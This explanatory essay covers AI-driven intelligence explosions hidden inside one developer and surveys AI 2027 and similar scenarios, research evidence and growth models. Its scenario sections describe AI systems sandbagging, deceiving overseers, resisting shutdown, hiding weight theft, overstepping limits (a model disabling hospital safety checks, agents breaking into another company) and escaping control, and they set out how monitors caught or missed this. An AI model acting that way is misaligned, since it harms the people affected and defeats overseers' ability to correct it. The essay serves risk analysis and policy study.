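# An intelligence explosion confined inside a single AI developer

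## What an intelligence explosion inside one developer would be

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research, the better systems that result speed it up further, and capability rises far faster than before. Much of it could take place inside a single developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. Suppose a developer finishes a new model and does not put it on sale. Instead, it runs many thousands of copies on its own computers to work on the next model. That model is better at the work, so the developer uses it to build the one after that, and repeats the process. Customers are then using a product several generations behind the newest model, and they have no easy way of knowing it.

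Release means making a model available to people outside the developer, whether to everyone or only to selected customers. Internal use, which laws and papers also call internal deployment, means use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without release. Developers already routinely use models internally before releasing them. For example, the charts in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have separate entries for Claude Mythos Preview at "internal access" and at release.

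### Good's argument and its modern form

The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Some quotations of the passage leave out this condition.

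The argument includes no estimate of how much better each successor would be, how long it would take to build or what it would cost. Its premise is also stronger than necessary, because the conclusion depends only on skill at designing machines. A machine could have that skill and still be poor at much else.

The fullest recent version of this idea is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. In the paper's account, AI systems take over research tasks, which in effect enlarges the research staff. The larger staff builds better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again. The paper concentrates on software because a better model can be put to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips must first be made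 in factories.

A single developer's AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. A model writes roughly half a million tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could produce about 20 million researcher-days of work every day. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that models as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, which nobody yet knows.

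Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, so this kind of feedback is not new, but the share of the work that machines do may differ. Several obstacles slow the loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on how strong these obstacles are.

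### How much of the loop AI performs in late 2026

The loop consists of writing code, running experiments, choosing what to investigate and training the successor. AI has gone furthest in writing code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025.

Models are also strong at running experiments when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) put in 3.1 workdays at the company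 for every human workday. The company says it now has an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still needs supervision, and people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Humans still do most of the work of choosing directions. High-level planning is a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents write. In one suggestive test, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and showed its models the session up to that point. A separate Claude that could see the outcome then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic picked moments when the human choice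 had room for improvement, so the result is better evidence that the models are improving than that they match people.

As for training successors, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller one, Luna (that is, to turn it from a raw model into a usable one), and had saved its researchers several weeks, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). At Anthropic, Claude leads 26% of model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The company uses "leads" to mean that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The full process is not yet automated, since people still select the goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects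 say the next era of human history is here*, published in August. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) reports could set its own research questions.

These figures don't measure research speed-up, which is the factor by which AI progress at a developer exceeds the pace it would have without AI help. A factor of 2 means two months of progress in one month. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Overall progress would rise by less than that, because computing power stays limited and the tasks that AI cannot do become the bottleneck, but how much less is disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times faster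 would make about twice the progress. Anthropic said that doubling progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, and the Redwood piece is openly sceptical of that figure.

### Doubts about whether the loop will close

Many researchers think the loop will not close, or not soon. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Sixteen of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Limited computing power was the constraint raised most often. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself at all. Academics were more sceptical than company staff. Company researchers said this was because academics had not watched the progress from inside, while sceptics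 said that companies answerable to investors have reason to exaggerate. Both explanations could be right. The interviews took place before any of the 2026 models were released.

Kirgis and colleagues supply more direct evidence. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers. The agents handled the engineering almost unaided. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the research was poor, and the graders gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

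The logs show fairly clearly what went wrong. Both agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the human authors, but abandoned them after tests too small to be reliable. One had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers rejected the drafts, the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. Both spent less than half of their model budgets. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failures.

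Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading machine-written work. Stronger models have since appeared, but the newer evidence does not remove the doubt. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the research group tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

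*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) suggests that progress on problems whose answers a computer can check may not carry over to the judgement that research requires. Much of the recent gain comes from training on such problems, and METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before is based largely on tests of the same kind. Many copies of one model, working on each other's output, may also converge on the same few ideas.

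Anthropic answers that AI seldom advances through great ideas. It says researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that agents are already good at this. On this view, a developer could speed up a great deal while people still chose the research directions. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much AI development at the leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores. The disagreement is mainly about this split, and the developers hold most of the data that could settle it.

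### Why outsiders look at release

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model around the time it comes out. Evaluators test it shortly before its release, and the developer publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the tests it went through. Then customers find its faults and journalists write about them. Even these sources leave things out. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card for GPT-5.6 doesn't mention the model's part in training Luna.

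*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by METR in January 2025, describes three ways a model can do harm before release. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued that powerful AI differs in this way from products such as cars, toys and medical devices. Concentrating on release makes sense for those products because they mainly endanger the people who use them.

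The first risk is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who steals them can run the model without any of the developer's restrictions. This risk is harder to reverse than the others because the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist, even if the developer withdraws the product or halts internal use. The second risk is that employees could use a powerful model for their own purposes, and a test done after internal use has begun does nothing to stop them. The third is that the model may pursue aims that nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy itself to outside computers or persuade people to help it, and some of this could happen during training.

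METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities both before release and before widespread internal use, to monitor internal use, and to disclose what they found. It conceded that secrecy gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to go after a model they have never heard of. In 2025 the argument that an AI's unintended aims could be dangerous rested mostly on reasoning. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents inside OpenAI had broken into another company, Hugging Face, which is at least a partial example of that danger.

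How much this matters depends on how long developers keep their strongest models internal. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected models with advanced coding or research ability to be increasingly reserved for companies' or governments' own use. The most common reason was that release would help competitors. The second was that a processor serving customers cannot also run research. The main consideration in favor of release was that developers need revenue and investors, and selling a model brings in both.

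### What confinement would change

An intelligence explosion is confined when the capabilities it produces do not reach the developer's rivals or the public. Confinement would weaken two common arguments that society will cope with dangerous AI.

An intelligence explosion inside one developer may not give outsiders a warning shot in time. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows outsiders a danger and prompts them to act. If a model runs only inside the developer, its staff may be the only witnesses to an accident. If AI progress is fast, the developer may also replace the model before anyone finishes investigating the accident.

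The other argument is that rules applied at release will catch dangerous systems. Some rules have a release trigger, meaning a duty begins only when the developer releases a model. A developer that keeps a model to itself has no duty under such a rule, however capable the model is. Neither argument fails completely, because internal agents can do damage outside the company, where the victims may notice, and lawmakers can write duties that start earlier.

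Whether a confined surge deserves serious worry depends on three questions, and answering one settles little about the others. The first is whether it could happen, given the frictions and the pressure to sell. The second is whether anyone outside would notice. Chan and colleagues think substantial automation could go unseen, while some of the interviewees expected departing employees and spies to reveal it. The third is whether anyone could act on what they learned. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that "the US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them". Officials could do so only if they knew there was something to find and had a legal power that covered it.

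## AI 2027 and similar scenarios: who knows what, month by month

Several writers have described in detail how an intelligence explosion inside one developer might unfold and who would know about it. The best-known scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. The group drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American developer called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind.

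Kokotajlo and his co-authors give OpenBrain's research speed-up for most stages. These figures, which the timeline below uses, cover only progress in algorithms (better methods of training and running models), not growth in computing power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors credit algorithms with about half of all AI progress, so a fourfold speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress only about twice as fast.

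| Date | What OpenBrain has | What the US government knows | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1, which is especially good at AI research | OpenBrain has assured officials that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests | Agent-0 is the newest product |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 in internal use (1.5 times) | No special briefing | OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after rivals match Agent-0 |
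| Late 2026 | Better versions of Agent-1 (rising to 2 times) | The Defense Department signs more contracts with OpenBrain | OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 (3 times) | A few dozen officials know what Agent-2 can do | Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini are still the newest products |
| February 2027 | Agent-2, which China steals | OpenBrain briefs security officials and reports the theft | No new product |
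| March to May 2027 | Agent-3, which codes better than any human (4 times) | The President and his advisers see an early version | Most people underestimate the pace of progress |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 (10 times) | The President's circle remains the best informed | No new product |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 | OpenBrain has the President's support against new regulation | OpenBrain announces human-level AI and releases Agent-3-mini |
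| August 2027 | Agent-3 (25 times) | The White House accepts that an intelligence explosion is under way | Agent-3-mini is in wide use |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 (50 times), and a staff memo warning that it may be working against the company | OpenBrain has told the President that its systems are obedient | Nothing about Agent-4 |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | Officials join a committee that oversees OpenBrain | The *New York Times* publishes the memo's warning |

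### Officials and spies know early

The secrecy begins in January 2027, when OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. Its safety team has found that the model, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain gives this danger as its reason, but it also wants the model for its own research. Training is still improving Agent-2, and products commonly follow internal results by a few months anyway, so a secret programme can come about without any executive planning one.

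In the AI Futures Project's scenario, 250 people are in the inner circle: 200 at OpenBrain and 50 officials from the White House, the Defense and Energy Departments, the cybersecurity agency and the US AI Safety Institute. Only ten of those at OpenBrain work on alignment, which means making a model's aims match its developer's intentions. Chinese spies also know about OpenBrain's work. In the real industry, security experts at major developers have told Kokotajlo that China has probably already penetrated their companies and could take anything it really wanted, according to Luisa Rodriguez's introduction to an interview with him.

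In February Chinese hackers use an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2's weights in under two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House. The Chinese developer DeepCent now has Agent-2, while American customers and America's allies still have no access to it. By August DeepCent is still two months behind OpenBrain. Its algorithms improve at 10 times the normal pace, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain, mainly because it has half as much computing power.

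Britain knows less than China because OpenBrain defines "deployment" narrowly. The company had promised to share its models with the UK's AI institute before deployment, but it counts only deployment to outsiders, so this release trigger doesn't apply to models used only internally. The European Union is no better informed, since OpenBrain hasn't offered its best models there. The definition of deployment is one of the few parts of the story that readers can check today, by looking at real agreements and laws.

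Early knowledge helps American officials less than one might expect. In February the President receives a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain. He listens to advisers from the tech industry and settles for stricter security terms in the company's defence contract. In May, some employees who sympathise with AI safety are pushed out through new security clearances because of fears that they might become whistleblowers. By August the White House has drawn up plans to take rival companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, and a much smaller group is planning for an AI's escape.

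Nearly all of these measures respond to China. The officials can see how capable the models are, and they understand theft and hacking, but they have little except OpenBrain's word on whether the models can be trusted. Congress has even less information. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that only the executive branch could stop the company at this point, because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed.

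### How far the public falls behind

AI 2027 gives no running figure for the gap between internal and public models, but its dates allow a rough estimate. A simple way is to count from the month OpenBrain first has a model clearly better than anything it sells. For Agent-1, the gap is a few months, from late 2025 to early 2026. Agent-2 opens a new gap in January 2027, which reaches six months by the end of June. The release of Agent-3-mini in July narrows the gap, to four months if the model is about as good as the first Agent-3, which dates from March. By the end of September, when OpenBrain is running Agent-4, the gap has grown to seven months.

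A seven-month delay hides more progress later in the surge than it does earlier. If each stated speed-up holds until the next one begins, the six months from January to June 2027 contain 28 months of algorithmic progress at the normal pace. The seven months from March to September contain 107 months of it, or almost nine years. Because computing power grows only at its usual rate, overall progress in those seven months comes to nearly five years.

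The same arithmetic applies to the rival. DeepCent's two-month deficit in August corresponds to about three years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

The public learns from the release of a weaker model that something large has happened, and in the story the release shocks Silicon Valley. It is less useful as a safety check, because outside evaluators are testing a reduced version of a system that OpenBrain has already used for four months and will replace with Agent-4 two months later. They receive the weaker model, Agent-3-mini, one week before release and find that, with further training on published data, it could help amateurs design a biological weapon.

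### The same evidence, two endings

OpenBrain's monitoring produces the first evidence against Agent-4 in September. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been secretly doing those tasks badly. Probes that read the model's internal activity also keep flagging deception and takeover. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, and the probes are prone to false alarms. The safety team presents its case in a memo and asks the company to suspend Agent-4. The leadership is interested but hesitates, because the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could let China take the lead.

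In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. *AI 2027* doesn't show OpenBrain sharing it with the government before then. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and the White House creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee must decide whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4, and the scenario's two endings branch from its vote.

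In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 behaves more cautiously while it designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own aims. OpenBrain puts Agent-5 into internal use in November. From then on, Agent-5 can hide incriminating evidence from the committee, and nobody with the power to stop it ever confirms the safety team's suspicions. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that December 2027 was probably the last month when humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, and in this ending the AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

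In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fears. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, quintupling the expertise on the project. The researchers isolate older copies of Agent-4 and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The copies cannot coordinate a story, so they contradict one another, and a lie detector trained on earlier falsehoods helps show what they were hiding. The company shuts Agent-4 down based on this evidence.

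The committee has the same evidence in both endings, so the outcome depends on whether people with authority and access to the model test the suspicion before Agent-4 has built its replacement. They have about a month to do it. The whistleblower mainly contributes the political pressure that makes such a test possible. The same leak in December would still have informed the public, but probably too late for anyone to act on it.

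### Closer rivals, a disloyal chief executive and a government project

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the original story's dates but changes two of its main assumptions. In this version, OpenBrain's two strongest American rivals are only one month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

Because the lead is narrow, the public becomes involved sooner. The companies need revenue and investors, so in May and June 2027 they release agents that can automate much of software engineering and other remote work. One rival's model, Neuro-2, removes a safety check from a hospital network's medication software, and four intensive-care patients die. The company's logs show that the model recognised the danger and did not tell the engineers. Congress then requires developers to give the Department of Energy their frontier models' weights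 for testing. As a result, about four months before the Agent-4 memo leaks, the government has legal access to the models and voters have a reason to care.

Even so, Washington doesn't know that Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers take its weights and has covered up the theft. In late October, the President orders every copy at OpenBrain shut down, unaware that the model is also running in China. Kokotajlo, commenting on this story, admitted that the slowdown ending of the original is flawed here, since a model like Agent-4 would probably find some way to resist.

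In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, only OpenBrain's chief executive and the AI systems that help him know what he is doing. By July 2027 he expects the government to step in soon. In August he has the company's AI systems secretly retrained to be loyal to him. Officials meet him every week and know roughly how capable the models are. Later they create an oversight committee, take away his special access and put decisions to a vote, but the models already serve him and can fool the auditors. The public sees new medicines and rising wealth, and increasingly admires him.

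The project's members put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator in this way at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI systems don't take over themselves. A LessWrong reader commenting on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* thought the people losing power would notice such a large shift, and expected fairly blatant manipulation followed by a cover-up. The reply assumed that Agent-5 is superhuman at politics, which is consistent with the story, but nobody has yet observed that ability. The project's practical advice depends less on this assumption. The project recommends giving governments and the public early visibility into developers and putting in place, by the time AI systems can conceal their goals, oversight that employees cannot tamper with.

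Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) describes a developer that does not know what its own model is doing. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, which includes a narrated version of the story, introduces Clymer as a technical AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. In the story, a company trains a model called U3 through repeated self-improvement, and U3 then automates the company's research. People worry about U3's aims and cannot follow its reasoning, but commercial and geopolitical competition outweighs their concerns. U3 appears cooperative while it covertly takes control of its creators' systems, so an inspector who relied on the company's honest opinion of U3 would learn nothing useful.

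Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, expected the government to be much more involved. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build human-level AI and then superintelligence. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence or protect it from foreign spies, and he expected the core researchers to work at a secure site. Officials in such a project would know what the models could do because they would help direct the work. Outsiders might see even less than they see of a commercial developer, because a commercial developer has products to sell.

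In all the AI Futures stories, officials learn what the models can do before they learn what goals the models have. The stories differ more in what the public learns and when, which seems to depend mostly on the size of the company's lead. A company with a comfortable lead can delay releases, while one that is a month ahead needs the revenue from them.

### What has happened to the dates

Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI. Their median forecasts, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

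Since then the forecast dates have moved later, then partway back. By July 2025 changes to the group's model had moved its median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that a further revision put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the story.

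Newer models then reversed the trend. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines an automated coder as AI that a leading developer would value more than all its human software engineers. The summer's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. Its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down, which the project had not made clear before. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives just under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, up from about 15%.

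The summer update also compares the original story with events. Real progress has run at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace, depending on which measures are included. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The project thinks its entry for early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very close. It also still thinks it was basically right to place the best Chinese models about six months behind.

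The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. The Chinese government hasn't merged the country's AI companies into a single effort, as it does in the scenario, and the project doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached the level of security it gave OpenBrain by then. The largest error was in how much the public would care about AI. The survey the project chose to measure this shows no rise, although the project believes AI is more prominent than it was a year ago.

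In November, after this grading, METR estimated that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. In the story, OpenBrain's algorithms improve at about twice the normal pace by the end of 2026, which makes overall progress about one and a half times as fast as normal. By that comparison, Anthropic is level with OpenBrain or slightly ahead, but the comparison is loose because METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks.

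Real events also differ from the story in ways that affect who knows what. At the start of 2026 several companies were competing closely for the lead, so the version with close rivals may be the better guide. Concern has also become public sooner. In the story, OpenBrain's safety staff argue their case internally until someone leaks it, whereas Fortune (2026) reported on a July 2026 open letter asking for government-backed ways to slow AI development. The letter followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which detected it days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

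### Disputes about the forecasting model

The original forecast relied heavily on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to the METR figures that Kokotajlo and his co-authors used, horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. They thought the doubling time might keep shrinking, so that by March 2027 a model could complete tasks that take a person years.

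The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings last 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and an infinite number of them add up to only 40 months. The forecast then reaches an unlimited time horizon after 40 months, whether today's models can handle tasks of a minute or of a day. A critic who writes under the name titotal objected in June 2025 that the starting data had too little influence on the result.

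The AI Futures Project has accepted much of this. In December 2025 it replaced a prominent graph because it had generated the original curve incorrectly. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecast dates can also differ greatly depending on whether each doubling of the horizon is assumed to take less time than the last.

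Its preferred method now starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading developers. In the simple version, the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is now 2, that the doubling time is five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

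This is easier to follow, but it depends on a starting figure that nobody has measured well. The project thinks the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is probably an overestimate. A METR study found a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believed was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. If the true figure were 1.04 and Kokotajlo's other estimates were right, the date would move to about spring 2030.

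Kokotajlo finds it striking that he gets nearly the same date from forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and developers' revenue. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the inputs to all three, and the update acknowledges that its contributors may have unconsciously favored results they already believed. Lifland responds to this problem by adding time for undiscovered mistakes. He did the same in 2025, when the model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his own was 2030. He now thinks his later date looks more accurate.

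Who knows what depends more on the speed of the surge than on its starting date. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought that the events of 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long, or happen five times as fast. At a fifth of the speed, the seven months from Agent-3's arrival to the end of September would become almost three years. In that time, legislatures could pass laws, staff could leave and talk, and rivals could catch up. A recent correction to the model makes a very fast surge less likely by including the time a developer needs to retrain its systems with each new algorithm.

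### What a scenario can show

Lifland told AXRP that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He said a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a specific one lets people think through consequences. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. The 50 officials and the 6–4 vote are therefore better read as illustrations than as predictions. The figures for computing power extend measured trends, but no trend determines how many people a company tells or whether an employee will leak a memo.

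Agent-4's motives are also speculative. Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would develop, and they call their account of Agent-4's thinking a best guess. The earlier months of the story are still useful to a reader who rejects that guess, because the secrecy in them comes from ordinary business decisions and would arise even if every model were obedient.

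Scenarios are more informative when someone changes an assumption and follows the consequences, as the version with close rivals does with the size of the lead. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* has five scenarios, ranging from a collapse of progress to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can check whether a policy holds up in all of them. The stories about a confined surge are less varied. Three come from one organisation, and Clymer and Aschenbrenner belong to the same small community of AI safety researchers and former OpenAI staff, so the stories agree partly because they share assumptions.

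A published scenario may also change what officials look for. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). That article covers the project's July 2026 follow-up essay, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing developers to be more transparent. Officials who have thought about OpenBrain can ask a real developer what it is running internally and who outside the company has tested it. In the scenario, Congress doesn't demand answers until October 2027.

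## Could one developer keep a rapid surge to itself? A worked case

The AI Futures Project chose many of the numbers in its stories by judgement, and a small calculation makes it easier to see which of them matter most than a story does. Suppose a developer starts three months ahead of its nearest rival and keeps its best models for internal use. For six months its research speed-up is 4, so it makes two years of progress in that time. The rival has weaker AI help and a speed-up of 1.5. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

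The case also holds the developer's stock of chips fixed, which makes the speed-up harder to reach. Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume that algorithms normally provide half of AI progress. If that is right and the other half stops, algorithms have to improve eight times as fast as usual for overall progress to be four times as fast.

### Acceleration without new chips

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, use a simple growth model to ask whether this could happen. The model tracks the developer's software level, which is how much research work its AI can do on a given set of chips. This level grows in proportion to total research effort to date raised to a power, r. Once AI does all the research, daily effort rises in proportion to the software level, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

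To double the software level, the developer must multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, so the time needed is multiplied by 2^(1/r − 1). If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each one takes twice as long as the last and the surge fades. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

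The table below applies this to the invented developer. It starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues take as the recent rate for software improvements alone.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for four doublings (16-fold) | Time for eight doublings (256-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 68 months | 96 years |
| 1 | the same | 18 months | 36 months |
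| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 15 months | 25 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 12 months | 15 months |

The last three rows differ little at first. The second doubling takes 4.0 months if r is 1.2 and 3.2 months if it is 1.9, so early on even the developer might not know which path it was following.

The values 1.2 and 1.9 are the ends of a range that Chan and colleagues take from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which gives central estimates for three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third rules out a surge that fades.

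The estimates also have known biases. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in a field, which could push r either way. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added computing power, which would make r too high. Most such estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make r too low.

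Chan and colleagues average the three subfields and calculate that software progress would reach ten times its present pace about 17 months after full automation. The eightfold pace in the worked case would come only slightly sooner. So the six-month surge would begin well over a year after AI had taken over the research, unless the sudden arrival of millions of AI researchers raised the pace immediately.

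Chan and colleagues split r into two parts, one for how strongly progress responds to more researchers working at the same time and one for how quickly ideas get harder to find. In that average, the first part is 1.40, which is odd because it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that this value cannot exceed 1, because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. If it is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17.

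A further limit is the time it takes to get from one generation of AI to the next, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The growth model treats improvement as continuous, so when r is above 1 it predicts infinite capability at a definite date. Ord shows that this cannot happen if the generation time has a minimum, however much each generation improves on the last. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, but he expects this to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

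If a large training run takes three months, the developer can train only two new generations in its six months, and each would have to improve on the last by a full year of normal progress. Developers can avoid part of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody has shown how much improvement this allows.

The growth model may also understate what would happen. Ord points out that it mostly describes growth in the number of AI researchers and largely leaves out growth in their intelligence. He therefore treats it as something of a lower bound, since a developer could always put some effort into making its models smarter.

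### The objection that experiments need computing power

AI research relies largely on experiments. If a developer has a million AI researchers but a fixed supply of chips to run their experiments, most of the researchers may be left waiting to run theirs. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections to a surge driven by software alone.

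Economists' standard formula for such limits combines two inputs, here AI labour and computing power, with a parameter ρ for how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, a fixed stock of chips caps the pace of progress, no matter how much AI labour the developer adds. If the inputs have equal weight, the cap is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace. That is 2 times today's pace when ρ is −1, 32 times when ρ is −0.2, and 1,024 times when ρ is −0.1.

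Estimates from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be from about 2 to 100. Critics at Epoch AI used a figure from American manufacturing, −0.4, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 6. If AI research worked like manufacturing, the hypothetical developer could never reach the eightfold pace it needs, and its overall speed-up would stop at about threefold.

Davidson has several replies. Economists have usually estimated ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while a surge would change it by several powers of ten. Their data also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter. In a small survey, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve, so a developer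 can run more of them on the same chips.

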